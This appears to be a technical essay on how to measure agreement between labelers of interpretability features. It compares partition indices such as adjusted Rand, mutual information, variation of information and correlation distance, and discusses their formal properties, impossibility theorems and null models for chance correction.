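The correlation of 0.87 shows that two people found the same features easy or hard. Paulo and Belrose didn't ask them to write labels, because a person may grasp a pattern they can't put into words. Two people could both find every odd passage while having different ideas of what the other four have in common. Each feature had only three to five questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so a model's result depends on which person it is compared with.

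Liu and colleagues' study shows more directly how ratings and meanings can diverge. Their agent describes what makes a feature fire, what output the feature promotes when amplified, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" and promote "cute". The researchers rated how plausible each account was. They also classified the relation between input and output as "Equivalent" if the meanings were the same, "Shift" if they were different but connected, and "Break" if there was no clear connection.

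The 0.84 and 0.58 aren't directly comparable. The first is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as nearly the same:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of features that one researcher rated $i$ and the other $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. When Liu and colleagues reduced the ratings to pass or fail, ordinary kappa was still 0.83, so weighting doesn't explain the gap. The researchers agreed much more about whether an account was plausible than about what kind of relation it described.

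The two researchers gave the same relation to 70 percent of the features. Liu and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, although a kappa of 0.58 is only "moderate" by Landis and Koch's bands. The two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 29 percent. If both researchers had used the three categories in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least one third, so they must have differed on how common each type was. This difference matters for one of the paper's main findings, that 70.7 percent of 215 features with well-supported descriptions have different meanings on the input and output sides, because that figure relies on the same three categories. A model assigned the categories for that figure, and the authors reviewed them.

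If the finding holds, it also limits what we can measure by predicting when a feature fires. One feature in the study fires on words about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. A labeler who looked at its inputs and one who looked at its outputs could both describe it correctly and still predict that it fires on different texts.

Chance can also inflate agreement between models. When two models judged how well the agent had explained the connection between input and output, they agreed on pass or fail 80.4 percent of the time. If each had passed 80 percent of the explanations, for example, they would have agreed on 68 percent by chance, and kappa would have been about 0.39.

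Jin and colleagues come closest to measuring this kind of agreement. Three people each wrote descriptions of 30 features and then predicted which of 15 new passages would make each feature fire. GPT-5-mini made predictions from model-written descriptions, and on average 97.3 percent of its predictions matched a person's. This is strong evidence that the people and the model expected features to fire on the same passages, though the people had also seen the example passages and may have relied on those instead of their own descriptions. Jin and colleagues didn't compare the descriptions themselves.

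In the same comparison, the features' scores from people and from the model had an average correlation of only 0.74. This is consistent with the high match rate because average scores were above 0.9 and varied little between features. The dozen or so predictions on which a person and the model differed could therefore noticeably change which features scored higher.

Liu and Deng's much larger study concerns a yes-or-no judgment. Their rule classes a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it most promotes or responds to are similar enough. For each layer they tested, they took 1,000 features that passed the rule and 1,000 that failed, so chance agreement was 50 percent and a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to raw agreement of about 92 percent. In the Gemma models only about a quarter of features pass, so kappa could be different for a random sample. Two raters can also agree that a feature has a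 clear meaning without agreeing on what it is. High scores don't guarantee a real meaning either, because Chen notes that SAEs trained on networks with random weights also do well on standard tests of labels.

No published study appears to give the same features to two labelers and compare the resulting groups with a partition index, such as the adjusted Rand index or mutual information. Kim and colleagues calculate a consensus score for their three labelers, but they score one feature at a time, so the score doesn't show whether the labelers group the features the same way. The hand-labeled features that McCann analyzed would be a convenient place to start because many of their labels already repeat. A second annotator would only need to label the same features without seeing the existing labels.

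## Which properties a measure can have at once

The choice of partition index can decide the result of a comparison between two labelers. To measure how often this happens, Gösgens and colleagues ran eight clustering algorithms with various settings on 16 datasets, which gave 8,688 pairs of groupings to compare with a reference. The adjusted Rand index and the variation of information disagreed about which grouping was better in 37.6 percent of the pairs. Normalized mutual information and the variation of information, which use the same entropies, disagreed in 40.3 percent. Two random choices would disagree in half.

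Some of this disagreement comes from a bias toward small or large groups. On ten of the datasets, Gösgens and colleagues compared a clustering into two groups with a clustering into twice as many groups as the reference. The Rand index was higher for the finer clustering all ten times and normalized mutual information eight times, while the variation of information favored two groups nine times. (The paper's text reverses the result for Rand, but its table and its analysis of Rand's bias both support this version.)

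The choice of index also mattered in the trial at a news aggregator. Two algorithms were scored against a grouping by hand of about 1,000 volleyball articles, and each then ran for a week against the existing system. Clicks rose by 2.7 percent with one algorithm and by 0.75 percent with the other, which had scored higher on Rand, on mutual information divided by the larger entropy, and on adjusted mutual information. Such trials are expensive, and their results may not apply to other uses, so Gösgens and colleagues listed properties that an index should have and worked out which indices have them.

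### Five properties

An index has maximal agreement if its highest value is always the same and it reaches that value only when the two labelings are identical. The second Wallace index lacks this property because it is 1 for labelings A and B, which differ.

A measure is symmetric if swapping the two labelings doesn't change the score. The Wallace indices aren't symmetric either, since A and B score 0.33 in one direction and 1 in the other.

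An index has the distance property if subtracting it from its maximum gives a metric, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. The Rand and Jaccard indices have this property, but the correlation coefficient does not. For example, suppose one labeling of four features joins only features 1 and 2, another joins only 3 and 4, and a third joins both pairs. One minus the correlation is 1.20 between the first two labelings, but only 0.37 between either of them and the third. The two smaller distances add up to 0.74, which is less than 1.20, so the triangle inequality fails.

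Monotonicity means that the score rises whenever one labeling changes to resemble the other more closely. Two kinds of change count as improvements:

- A perfect split divides a group without separating any features that the other labeling puts together. For A, splitting C's group {1,5} is a perfect split, because feature 1 is about mathematics and feature 5 about law.
- A perfect merge combines two groups that lie inside one group of the other labeling. For A, merging B's groups {1,2} and {3,4} is a perfect merge.

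Gösgens and colleagues prove that any change that adds agreement on some pairs without removing it on others is a sequence of these two moves.

Splitting all six groups of C in this way produces D, the labeling that groups nothing, so every monotone index must score D above C when comparing them with A. This requirement is reasonable, because C joins only pairs that A separates, and D avoids those mistakes by joining none. It also explains why the variation of information ranks D ahead of C, which looked like a flaw. D's tie with B on mutual information is harder to defend.

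Mutual information divided by the larger entropy is not monotone. Suppose a labeling has the groups {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,…,12}. Merging the first two groups brings it closer to A, but the score stays at 0.58 because the merge changes neither the mutual information nor the larger entropy, which is A's. Dividing by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies instead raises the score from 0.65 to 0.73 after the merge. Vinh and colleagues recommended the larger entropy partly because it gives a metric, but using it means giving up monotonicity. Gösgens and colleagues consider monotonicity the most important property and advise against this version.

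A measure has a constant baseline if random labelings get the same average score whatever their group sizes. In a random labeling, the group sizes are fixed and every way of distributing the features among the groups is equally likely. The Rand index does not have a constant baseline. Against A, random labelings average 0.60 with three groups of four, 0.69 with six groups of two, and 0.73 with every feature in its own group. The correlation coefficient averages 0 in all three cases, and the Sokal–Sneath index averages 0.5.

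The bias depends on the group sizes, not just the number of groups. A labeling with one group of eight features and four features on their own has five groups to A's three, but it joins 28 pairs to A's 18. The Jaccard index is biased toward labelings that join more pairs, so a random labeling with these five group sizes typically scores about 0.20 against A, while one with three groups of four scores about 0.16. Giving two labelers the same number of labels therefore doesn't remove the bias. Gösgens and colleagues say that the constant-baseline property can be ignored only when all the group sizes are known in advance, and they know of no application where that is the case.

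### Which indices have which properties

| Index | Maximal agreement | Symmetry | Distance | Monotonicity | Constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jaccard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wallace | No | No | No | No | No |
| Adjusted Rand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation coefficient | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sokal–Sneath | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
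| Correlation distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Mutual information / mean entropy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mutual information / larger entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Variation of information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adjusted mutual information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Gösgens and colleagues treat monotonicity and constant baseline as essential, which leaves the adjusted Rand index, the correlation coefficient, the Sokal–Sneath index and adjusted mutual information. They also keep the correlation distance, a version of the correlation coefficient whose baseline is very nearly constant.

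They then drop the adjusted Rand index because it lacks two stricter properties that the correlation coefficient and the Sokal–Sneath index have. One is a fixed lowest value for labelings that disagree on every pair. Two labelings can disagree on every pair only if one puts all the items in a single group and the other puts each item in its own group, so lacking this property has little practical effect.

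The other is strong monotonicity, which requires the score to fall when a disagreement is added and nothing else changes. With pair counts $N_{11}=1$, $N_{10}=2$, $N_{01}=1$ and $N_{00}=0$, the adjusted Rand index is −0.50. If $N_{10}$ rises to 3, the index rises to −0.43. But this happens only when agreement is already below chance, and it can't happen on a fixed set of features, where one count can't rise unless another falls. These are weak reasons to abandon a familiar index. In the experiments on 16 datasets, the adjusted Rand index and the correlation coefficient disagreed in 8.3 percent of cases, so switching would change few conclusions.

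The choice among the four remaining indices depends on the task. The correlation distance suits tasks that need a metric, such as grouping many labelers by how similar their labelings are. Adjusted mutual information gives more weight to small groups but takes longer to compute, and its computing time grows with the number of features times the number of groups. This matters for very large datasets, but with 16,384 features and 256 labels the product is only about 4 million, so speed shouldn't rule out this index for feature labels.

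Which properties an index has is a mathematical fact, but choosing which ones to require takes judgment. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* describes an assessment of 56 indices against six properties, in which several variants of normalized mutual information did especially well. Gösgens and colleagues reject that family because it lacks a constant baseline. They also leave out a condition that earlier researchers proposed for grouping texts. Under this condition, adding a stray item to an already mixed group should lower the score less than adding it to a clean one. Gösgens and colleagues call the claim behind it subjective. The condition has some appeal for feature labels, since many features have no clear pattern and a labeler may put them all under "miscellaneous". One more misplaced feature does less harm there than under "plural nouns".

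The news trial also shows the limits of choosing an index by its properties. Adjusted mutual information is monotone and has a constant baseline, yet it gave a better score to the algorithm that users liked less. The Jaccard index and the variation of information gave a better score to the algorithm users preferred, although neither has a constant baseline. Gösgens and colleagues suggest that adjusted mutual information gave too much weight to small groups for this use. None of their properties covers how an index should balance small and large groups.

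### Distances that add up step by step

Meilă started from the lattice of partitions, which arranges all possible labelings in layers. The labeling with every feature in one group is at the top, and the labeling with each feature in its own group is at the bottom. A line connects two labelings if splitting one group of the first in two gives the second. Meilă asked which distances between labelings are sums of the steps along these lines, and proposed five axioms. Let $T$ be the top labeling, $D$ the bottom one, and $X \times Y$ the labeling whose groups are all the overlaps between a group of $X$ and a group of $Y$.

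1. Symmetry: $d(X,Y) = d(Y,X)$.
2. Additivity along refinements: $d(T,X) + d(X,D) = d(T,D)$.
3. Additivity through the overlaps: $d(X,Y) = d(X, X \times Y) + d(X \times Y, Y)$.
4. Convex additivity: if $Y$ only splits groups of $X$, then $d(X,Y)$ is the sum of the distances inside each group of $X$, weighted by the group's share of the features.
5. Scale: the distance from $T$ to $K$ equal groups is $\log K$.

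Meilă proved that the variation of information is the only measure that satisfies all five.

The toy labelings illustrate the axioms. The distances from the top labeling to A (1.585 bits) and from A to B (1 bit) add up to the direct distance from the top to B (2.585 bits). Splitting B's pairs to reach D adds 1 more bit, for 3.585 in total. The third axiom covers labelings such as A and C, neither of which refines the other. Their overlaps are single features, so $A \times C$ is D. The distance from A to C is 3 bits, the sum of 2 from A to D and 1 from D to C, so D lies on a straight line between them.

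Whether D belongs there depends on the use. Meilă gives the example of dividing an image into segments, where breaking some pixels off a segment is a smaller mistake than moving them to another segment. The third axiom is reasonable in that case, but it is a poor choice if two labelings should count as close only when they have similar numbers of groups.

Convex additivity makes the distance local, meaning that the effect of splitting one group doesn't depend on how the other features are grouped. If a labeler halves A's mathematics group and leaves the other eight features as they were, the variation of information is one third of a bit, because halving a group contributes 1 bit times its share of the features, which here is a third. Meilă considers locality the most important property for understanding a distance. The Jaccard and adjusted Rand indices are not local.

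The variation of information has no upper limit that holds for sets of every size, and Meilă proved that this can't be fixed without losing something else. Keep the first four axioms, but replace the fifth with the weaker condition that the distance from $T$ to $K$ equal groups, $h(K)$, never falls as $K$ grows. Splitting everything into $K$ equal groups and then each group into $M$ has to cost as much as splitting into $KM$ groups at once, so

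$$h(KM) = h(K) + h(M)$$

The only functions that satisfy this and never decrease are multiples of the logarithm, which grows without limit. Therefore, if a measure is symmetric, satisfies the condition on $h$, and depends on the shares of features in the groups rather than their total number, it cannot follow the lattice (the second and third axioms), be convexly additive and be bounded all at once.

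Three measures each give up one of these properties:

| Measure | Follows the lattice | Convexly additive | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation of information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rand distance, slightly rescaled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classification error | No | Yes | Yes |

The Rand distance isn't convexly additive because it weights each group by the square of its share. The classification error pairs each group of one labeling with at most one group of the other, choosing the pairs that share the most features, and measures the fraction of features left over. Researchers use the same kind of one-to-one assignment to match features between dictionaries. The classification error is 0.50 for A and B and 0.75 for A and C.

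Meilă calls the classification error very intuitive, while Gösgens, in *Validating Validation Measures for Clustering and Classification*, dismisses matching-based measures as complicated and lacking good properties. The toy case supports part of that criticism. Suppose a labeler divides A's mathematics group into {1,2}, {3} and {4}, then merges {3} with {4}. The labeling is now closer to A, but the classification error stays at 2 of the 12 features, because the best match for A's group still covers only two of its four features.

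When there are many labels, a bounded measure changes little as a labeling gets finer. The classification error between one big group and $K$ equal groups is $1 - 1/K$, so doubling $K$ from 128 to 256 raises it only from 0.992 to 0.996. The same change raises the variation of information from 7 bits to 8.

The theorem is also less restrictive for a single dictionary. On a fixed set of $n$ features, the variation of information can't exceed $\log_2 n$, which is 14 bits for 16,384 features. Dividing by 14 gives a score between 0 and 1 and keeps all the additive properties. The score then depends on $n$, which breaks one of Meilă's conditions, but that matters only when researchers compare scores between dictionaries of different sizes.

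### Why no index has all five properties

No index in the table of properties has all three of distance, monotonicity and an exactly constant baseline. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021) proved in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* that no measure comparing two sets of yes-or-no answers can have all three. Two labels for a feature give such answers when they are used to predict which passages make the feature fire.

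The proof needs only three distances. Suppose there are $n$ passages and the first label predicts firing on just one of them.

- $x$ is its distance from a label that predicts firing on one different passage.
- $y$ is its distance from a label that predicts firing on the same passage and one more.
- $z$ is its distance from a label that predicts firing on two different passages.

A random label with one predicted firing hits the right passage with probability $1/n$, and one with two predicted firings includes it with probability $2/n$. A constant baseline makes the average distance the same in both cases:

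$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,x = \frac{2}{n}\,y + \frac{n-2}{n}\,z$$

Two labels that each predict a different single passage are both at distance $y$ from the label that predicts both passages, so by the triangle inequality the distance between them satisfies $x \le 2y$. Substituting this into the equation gives $x \ge z$. But monotonicity requires $z > x$, because dropping one of two wrong predictions is an improvement. A measure therefore cannot have all three properties.

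Researchers comparing feature predictions therefore have to choose between a measure with a constant baseline and one that is a distance. Cohen's kappa and the correlation coefficient have a constant baseline but aren't distances. One minus the overlap (the Jaccard index) is a distance, but the overlap expected by chance rises with the number of firings the labels predict. Such biases affect any system tuned to raise the score. Gösgens notes that rain forecasters tuned to the F1 score, which ranks predictions in the same order as the overlap, will predict more rain than forecasters tuned to accuracy.

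Pair-counting indices apply the same formulas to pairs of features instead of passages, but the theorem doesn't transfer automatically. A label can predict any combination of passages, whereas a labeler who joins feature 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 has also joined 1 with 3. In *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, Gösgens and colleagues announced a theorem for pair-counting indices as ongoing work. The proof for yes-or-no answers in fact carries over to any set of at least four features, because it never needs more than two joined pairs, and those pairs don't have to share a feature. With all other features left alone, the three distances become:

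| Distance | First labeling joins | Second labeling joins |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | {1,2} | {3,4} |
| $y$ | {1,2} | {1,2} and {3,4} |
| $z$ | {1,2} | {1,3} and {2,4} |

The equation still holds if $n$ is now the number of pairs. Splitting {2,4} is a perfect split for the first labeling, so monotonicity again requires $z > x$.

A similar argument covers indices that use the whole contingency table, such as those based on mutual information. It uses the distance between the labeling that joins only {1,2} and a random labeling that joins two separate pairs. If neither pair is {1,2}, monotonicity makes this distance greater than it would be with either pair joined alone. If one of them is {1,2}, the triangle inequality makes the distance at least half of what it would be with only the other pair joined. In both cases, the distance is at least the average of the distances with each pair joined alone,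 and in the first case it is greater. Random labelings with two joined pairs are therefore farther away on average than those with one, but a constant baseline requires the two averages to be equal. The argument requires only that the index treat all features alike, so no future correction of mutual information can have all three properties either.

An index needs monotonicity, because without it a higher score would not have to mean greater similarity. Giving up the distance property instead leaves a family of measures. Gösgens and colleagues show that, under some smoothness conditions, all yes-or-no measures with the remaining properties have the same form and differ only in the denominator. In the notation for pairs, the numerator is $M N_{11} - m_1 m_2$, which compares the observed number of shared pairs with the number expected by chance. The correlation coefficient divides this by the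 geometric mean of $m_1(M-m_1)$ and $m_2(M-m_2)$. Dividing by the harmonic mean gives twice the Sokal–Sneath index minus one. This helps explain why the two indices so rarely disagree.

### Correlation distance as a near escape

The other option is to accept a baseline that is almost constant. The correlation distance converts the correlation coefficient into an angle:

$$CD = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(CC)$$

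The distance is 0 for identical labelings, close to 0.5 on average for unrelated ones, and at most 1. The distance from A is 0.33 for B and 0.56 for C, so C is slightly farther from A than a typical random labeling is.

The correlation coefficient compares two lists of ones and zeros. Subtracting each list's average and scaling the result to length 1 gives a point on a sphere in a space with one dimension per pair. The correlation coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two points, and angles between points on a sphere obey the triangle inequality. In the earlier case with four features, the correlation distance is 0.28 from either single-pair labeling to the one that joins both pairs, and 0.56 between the two single-pair labelings. The two shorter distances now add up to exactly the longer one.

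*The Hyperspherical Geometry of Community Detection* (2021) extends this picture to a sphere, with coarse labelings near one pole and fine ones near the other. Latitude then roughly represents how fine a labeling is, and the correlation distance between two labelings roughly corresponds to their difference in longitude. The distance therefore depends mainly on what the labelings group together and little on how fine the groups are.

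The baseline isn't exactly constant because the arccosine is nonlinear. The error is largest for very small sets. If both labelings join a single pair, the average for random labelings is 0.44 with three features, 0.47 with four and 0.497 with 12. Random labelings with B's group sizes are on average 0.4999 from A. Gösgens and colleagues ran simulations with up to 1,000 items, and their statistical tests detected no departure from a constant baseline. A simpler conversion, $\sqrt{2(1-CC)}$, also gives a metric, but its baseline varies more.

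This version also gives a value for D, where the ordinary correlation formula divides zero by zero. Gösgens and colleagues place D at its own point on the sphere, at right angles to every labeling except itself and the one that puts everything in a single group, so its distance from A, B and C is exactly 0.5. This is the right score because D groups nothing and so contains no information about A's groups.

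### When neither labeling is the reference

Two automated labelers have equal standing, so any single score that compares them must be symmetric. They also choose their own labels, so nobody knows the group sizes in advance, and a score without a constant baseline will depend partly on how specific the labels are. The raw Rand index, the Jaccard index and ordinary normalized mutual information all have this problem. Monotonicity still makes sense without a reference, because measured agreement should rise if one labeler changes a label to match the other's grouping and changes nothing else.

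The usual reason for wanting a measure to be a distance is that a reference may only approximate the truth, and the triangle inequality limits how much the reference's error can affect a comparison. The inequality is also useful when there is no reference, because it makes disagreement evidence of error. If two labelers are 0.56 apart, at least one of them must be 0.28 or more from the correct grouping, whatever that is. But labelers who agree may still be wrong, because they can share a bias.

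For most comparisons of two labelers, the correlation coefficient is a good main score, and its arccosine provides a distance for comparing three or more labelers. The variation of information is worth adding when a researcher wants to know where the disagreement lies. If two labelers both subdivide the same broad subjects, convex additivity makes their total distance a sum with one term per subject, so the researcher can see, for example, whether a large total comes almost entirely from features about code. The variation of information has no constant baseline, so these terms are safer for locating disagreement between two labelers than for ranking labelers whose labels differ in granularity.

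None of these properties solves the problem of labels that never repeat. If two labelers each write a unique sentence for every feature, both produce the partition D. Any measure with the maximal agreement property must then give them a perfect score, even if their sentences contradict each other on every feature.

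## What counts as agreement by chance

Unrelated labelings rarely score zero on an uncorrected index. Suppose two labelers each divide 16,384 features at random among 256 labels, with 64 features per label. Their mutual information still averages about 2.2 bits out of a possible 8, so their normalized mutual information is about 0.28. The 64 features under one labeler's label can't spread evenly over the other labeler's 256 labels, and any unevenness raises the mutual information. With 16 labels of 1,024 features each, the average normalized score is below 0.01. Vinh and colleagues stress that information measures need correction most when there are few objects per group, which is common with feature labels.

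The usual correction has the same form for every index:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{S - E}{S_{\max} - E}$$

Here $S$ is the observed score, $E$ is the average score of unrelated labelings, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. Unrelated labelings score 0 on average, identical ones score 1, and labelings that agree less than unrelated ones do on average score below 0. The correction is meant to give an index a constant baseline, but it depends on a null model, which specifies what "unrelated" means.

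### Shuffling the labels

The standard null model is the permutation model. It leaves one labeling alone and deals the labels of the other out again at random, using each label as often as before. Take A and B from the toy case. A joins 18 of the 66 pairs and B joins 6, so after a shuffle any pair joined by A has a 6 in 66 chance of being joined by B too. On average the two labelings share $18 \times 6/66 = 1.64$ joined pairs. In general the average is $m_1 m_2/M$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of pairs that the labelings join and $M$ is the number of all pairs. Putting this average into the correction for the Rand index, whose maximum is 1, gives the adjusted Rand index:

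$$ARI = \frac{N_{11} - m_1m_2/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(m_1+m_2) - m_1m_2/M}$$

For A and B this is $(6-1.64)/(12-1.64) = 0.42$.

Adjusted mutual information requires the average over whole contingency tables. If a row has $a$ features and a column has $b$, a shuffle puts $n$ features in their shared cell with probability

$$P(n) = \binom{b}{n}\binom{N-b}{a-n}\bigg/\binom{N}{a}$$

where $N$ is the number of features. The expected mutual information is the sum, over all cells and all values of $n$, of this probability times the cell's contribution to mutual information. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* shows that the same method gives exact averages for any index built by adding up a function of the cells, which includes the pair-counting indices.

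The expected mutual information is easy to calculate in the toy case. After a shuffle, the two features in one of B's groups belong to the same subject with probability 3/11. When they don't, knowing B still leaves one bit of uncertainty about each feature's subject, so the average uncertainty is 8/11 of a bit. The expected mutual information is therefore $1.58 - 0.73 = 0.86$ bits, allowing for rounding. With the mean of the two entropies, 2.08 bits, as the maximum, the adjusted score for A and B is $(1.58-0.86)/(2.08-0.86) = 0.59$.

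| Compared with A | Joined pairs shared (expected) | Adjusted Rand | Mutual information (expected) | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 (1.64) | 0.42 | 1.58 (0.86) | 0.59 |
| C | 0 (1.64) | −0.16 | 0.58 (0.86) | −0.22 |
| D | 0 (0) | 0 | 1.58 (1.58) | 0 |

D scores zero on both because each of its labels occurs only once, so shuffling them doesn't change the grouping and the observed score equals the expected score. The high mutual information that made D look as good as B therefore disappears, as it does with reduced mutual information.

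The score still depends on the choice of maximum, so that choice needs to be reported with it. The adjusted mutual information of A and B is 0.59 when the maximum is the mean of the two entropies, 0.42 when it is the larger, and 1 when it is the smaller.

Warrens (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Cohen’s Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index*, showed that the adjusted Rand index equals Cohen's kappa computed on pairs of objects. A and B agree on 54 of 66 pairs, or 0.818. By chance, both would join a pair with probability $(18 \times 6)/66^2$ and both would keep it apart with probability $(48 \times 60)/66^2$, for a total of 0.686. Kappa is then $(0.818-0.686)/(1-0.686) = 0.42$.

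This correction for chance works even though pairs of features are not independent, because averages don't require independence. The textbook standard error formula for kappa assumes independence, so it is wrong for the adjusted Rand index, because the 66 pairs formed from twelve features provide far less evidence than 66 separate judgments would.

### What the random labelings should have in common with the real ones

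The permutation model fixes the size of every group, but most grouping methods don't fix group sizes. Gates and Ahn therefore work out two alternatives. One fixes only the number of groups and treats every partition with that number as equally likely. The other treats every possible partition as equally likely.

For the Rand index, each model needs only the probability $p$ that a random labeling joins a given pair:

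| What the null model fixes | Probability of joining a pair | Approximation for large $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | $m/M$ | – |
| Number of groups, $K$ | $S(N-1,K)/S(N,K)$ | $1/K$ |
| Neither | $B_{N-1}/B_N$ | $(\ln N)/N$ |

$S(N,K)$ is the number of ways to divide $N$ features into $K$ groups, and $B_N$ is the number of ways to divide them into any number of groups. We can count the divisions that put two given features together by setting one of them aside, dividing the other $N-1$, and then adding it to its partner's group. The probability that a random division puts the two together is therefore $S(N-1,K)/S(N,K)$ if the number of groups is fixed at $K$, and $B_{N-1}/B_N$ if it isn't fixed. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are these probabilities for two independent random divisions, their expected Rand index is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

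Gates and Ahn also distinguish two-sided comparisons, in which both labelings are random, from one-sided ones, which hold a reference fixed and compare it with random labelings. The permutation model gives the same result either way. The other models don't, as the adjusted Rand index against A shows:

| Null model | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes fixed | 0.42 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Number of groups fixed, two-sided | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
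| Number of groups fixed, A held fixed | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Neither fixed, two-sided | 0.33 | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| Neither fixed, A held fixed | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.21 |

B always scores highest and C lowest, but whether C and D score above chance depends on the model of chance. Under the last model, D scores 0.21 even though it puts every feature in its own group. This is because random partitions of 12 features usually join some pairs that A separates, while D joins no pairs at all.

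The choice of chance model can also change the ranking on real data. Gates and Ahn used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort 1,797 images of handwritten digits into ten groups 400 times, from different starting points. Nearly every run produced different group sizes. When they replaced the permutation model with a one-sided model that fixed only the number of groups, most of the runs changed rank.

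They also grouped tissue samples from 35 cancer gene-expression studies and compared each result with a reference grouping. In seven studies, the grouping agreed with the reference better than chance under the permutation model but worse than chance under the one-sided model with a fixed number of groups. In three studies, it was the other way around. In some of these ten studies, the adjusted Rand index was above 0.4 under the permutation model, which most readers would take as clear evidence of agreement.

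Uneven group sizes can cause such a reversal. Suppose a labeler gives ten of the 12 toy features the label "miscellaneous" and gives each of the other two, both about code, its own label. Compared with A, this labeling scores 0.04 under the permutation model and −0.33 under the one-sided model with three groups. Most random labelings with three groups are more even, so they keep apart more of the pairs that A keeps apart. The permutation model holds group sizes fixed, so its score measures only whether the right features are in the large group. A researcher who thinks overusing "miscellaneous" is itself a mistake should prefer the one-sided score.

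Sundqvist, Chiquet and Rigaill (2020), in *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index*, also reject fixed group sizes, but use a multinomial model instead. Each object receives its pair of labels at random from a fixed set of probabilities, so group sizes vary from sample to sample. This treats the objects as a sample from a larger population, which suits a researcher who labels 1,000 features out of 16,384 and wants to draw conclusions about the rest. They find that their index can differ greatly from the usual adjusted Rand index on small samples but is almost identical on large ones, so the choice matters little for a whole dictionary.

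The obvious way to use a model of this kind gives the wrong baseline. Estimating the label probabilities from A and B gives one third for each of A's labels and one sixth for each of B's. Independent draws with these probabilities share $66 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{6} = 3.67$ joined pairs on average. But the groups in a random draw are usually less even than the probabilities used to draw them, so if we estimate new probabilities from each draw, as we did from the real labelings, we subtract too much. The numerator of the adjusted score then averages −2.4 pairs for unrelated labelings, when it should average zero.

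Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) explain in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* that the corrected score is sure to average zero if the null model uses nothing from the data, or if it holds fixed whatever it uses. The permutation model meets this condition because it holds fixed the group sizes it takes from the data. A model that estimates a quantity from the data and then lets it vary may not give an average of zero. Lippitt and colleagues construct an index that is never above zero after such a correction. According to Sundqvist and colleagues, a 1984 version of the adjusted Rand index made a similar error by treating the average of a square as the square of the average. They think this gave the multinomial approach an undeserved bad reputation, and their own version uses an unbiased estimate.

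### Labelers who invent their own labels

Gates and Ahn advise choosing the random model according to what the grouping method fixes. This is easy when a language model must choose from a list of 50 categories, since the list limits the number of groups. A language model that writes its own labels fixes neither the number of groups nor their sizes, which seems to favor the random model in which all partitions are equally likely.

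Real labels divide features much less evenly than a typical random partition does. The 722 hand-labeled features that McCann analyzed had 235 different labels. Of these, 129 appeared only once, and the most common covered 101 features. A random partition of 722 features would typically have about 145 groups, only about five of them with a single feature, and the largest would have around a dozen. A baseline built from such partitions therefore relies on group sizes unlike those that real labelers produce. Gates and Ahn recognize the general problem and suggest using other distributions, such as ones that favor very uneven group sizes or that match a method's output.

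The permutation model is therefore the best default for language-model labelers, even though they don't fix their group sizes. It holds the label frequencies fixed and tests whether the labels fall on the same features. Its drawback is that the score doesn't reflect whether two labelers divide the features equally finely. In a simulation, Gates and Ahn compared an even labeling of 1,000 items with randomized labelings that became increasingly uneven. The score stayed near zero under the permutation model but changed with the unevenness under the model with a fixed number of groups. Researchers can make up for this drawback by reporting the number of labels and the size of the largest group alongside the score.

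Shuffling labels across all features can still set the chance level too low. Suppose the features come from several layers, and both labelers describe early-layer features as single words and late-layer features as topics. Their labels would agree more than shuffled labels do, even if they agreed no more than chance within each layer. Shuffling labels only within each layer corrects for this. Similarly, shuffling only among features that fire equally often corrects for agreement that comes from firing frequency.

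No null model helps if both labelers write a unique label for every feature. A model that fixes neither the number nor the sizes of the groups gives them a perfect score, whatever the labels mean. A model that fixes either one makes the observed, expected and maximum scores equal, so the correction divides zero by zero. Lippitt and colleagues then set the result to zero by convention, since the labelings agree no more than expected. Zero is more sensible than a perfect score, but it still doesn't measure whether the labelers agree.

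### How close random directions come

Matched directions need a baseline too, because a search through thousands of directions will find a fairly close one by luck. Suppose all the features are random directions in $d$ dimensions. The cosine between any two is roughly normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ candidates, about $Fe^{-dt^2/2}$ will exceed $t$. The best match should be near the value of $t$ at which this number falls to one:

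$$Fe^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the formula gives 0.16. This is slightly too high, and a more careful calculation gives about 0.14. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the chance level from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines, and the results are within 0.03 percent of measured baselines for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

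The random level depends heavily on the width of the network. *PhysSAE* classes a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency. For 1,000 features, that value would be close to the random level in 128 dimensions but about three times the random level in 768.

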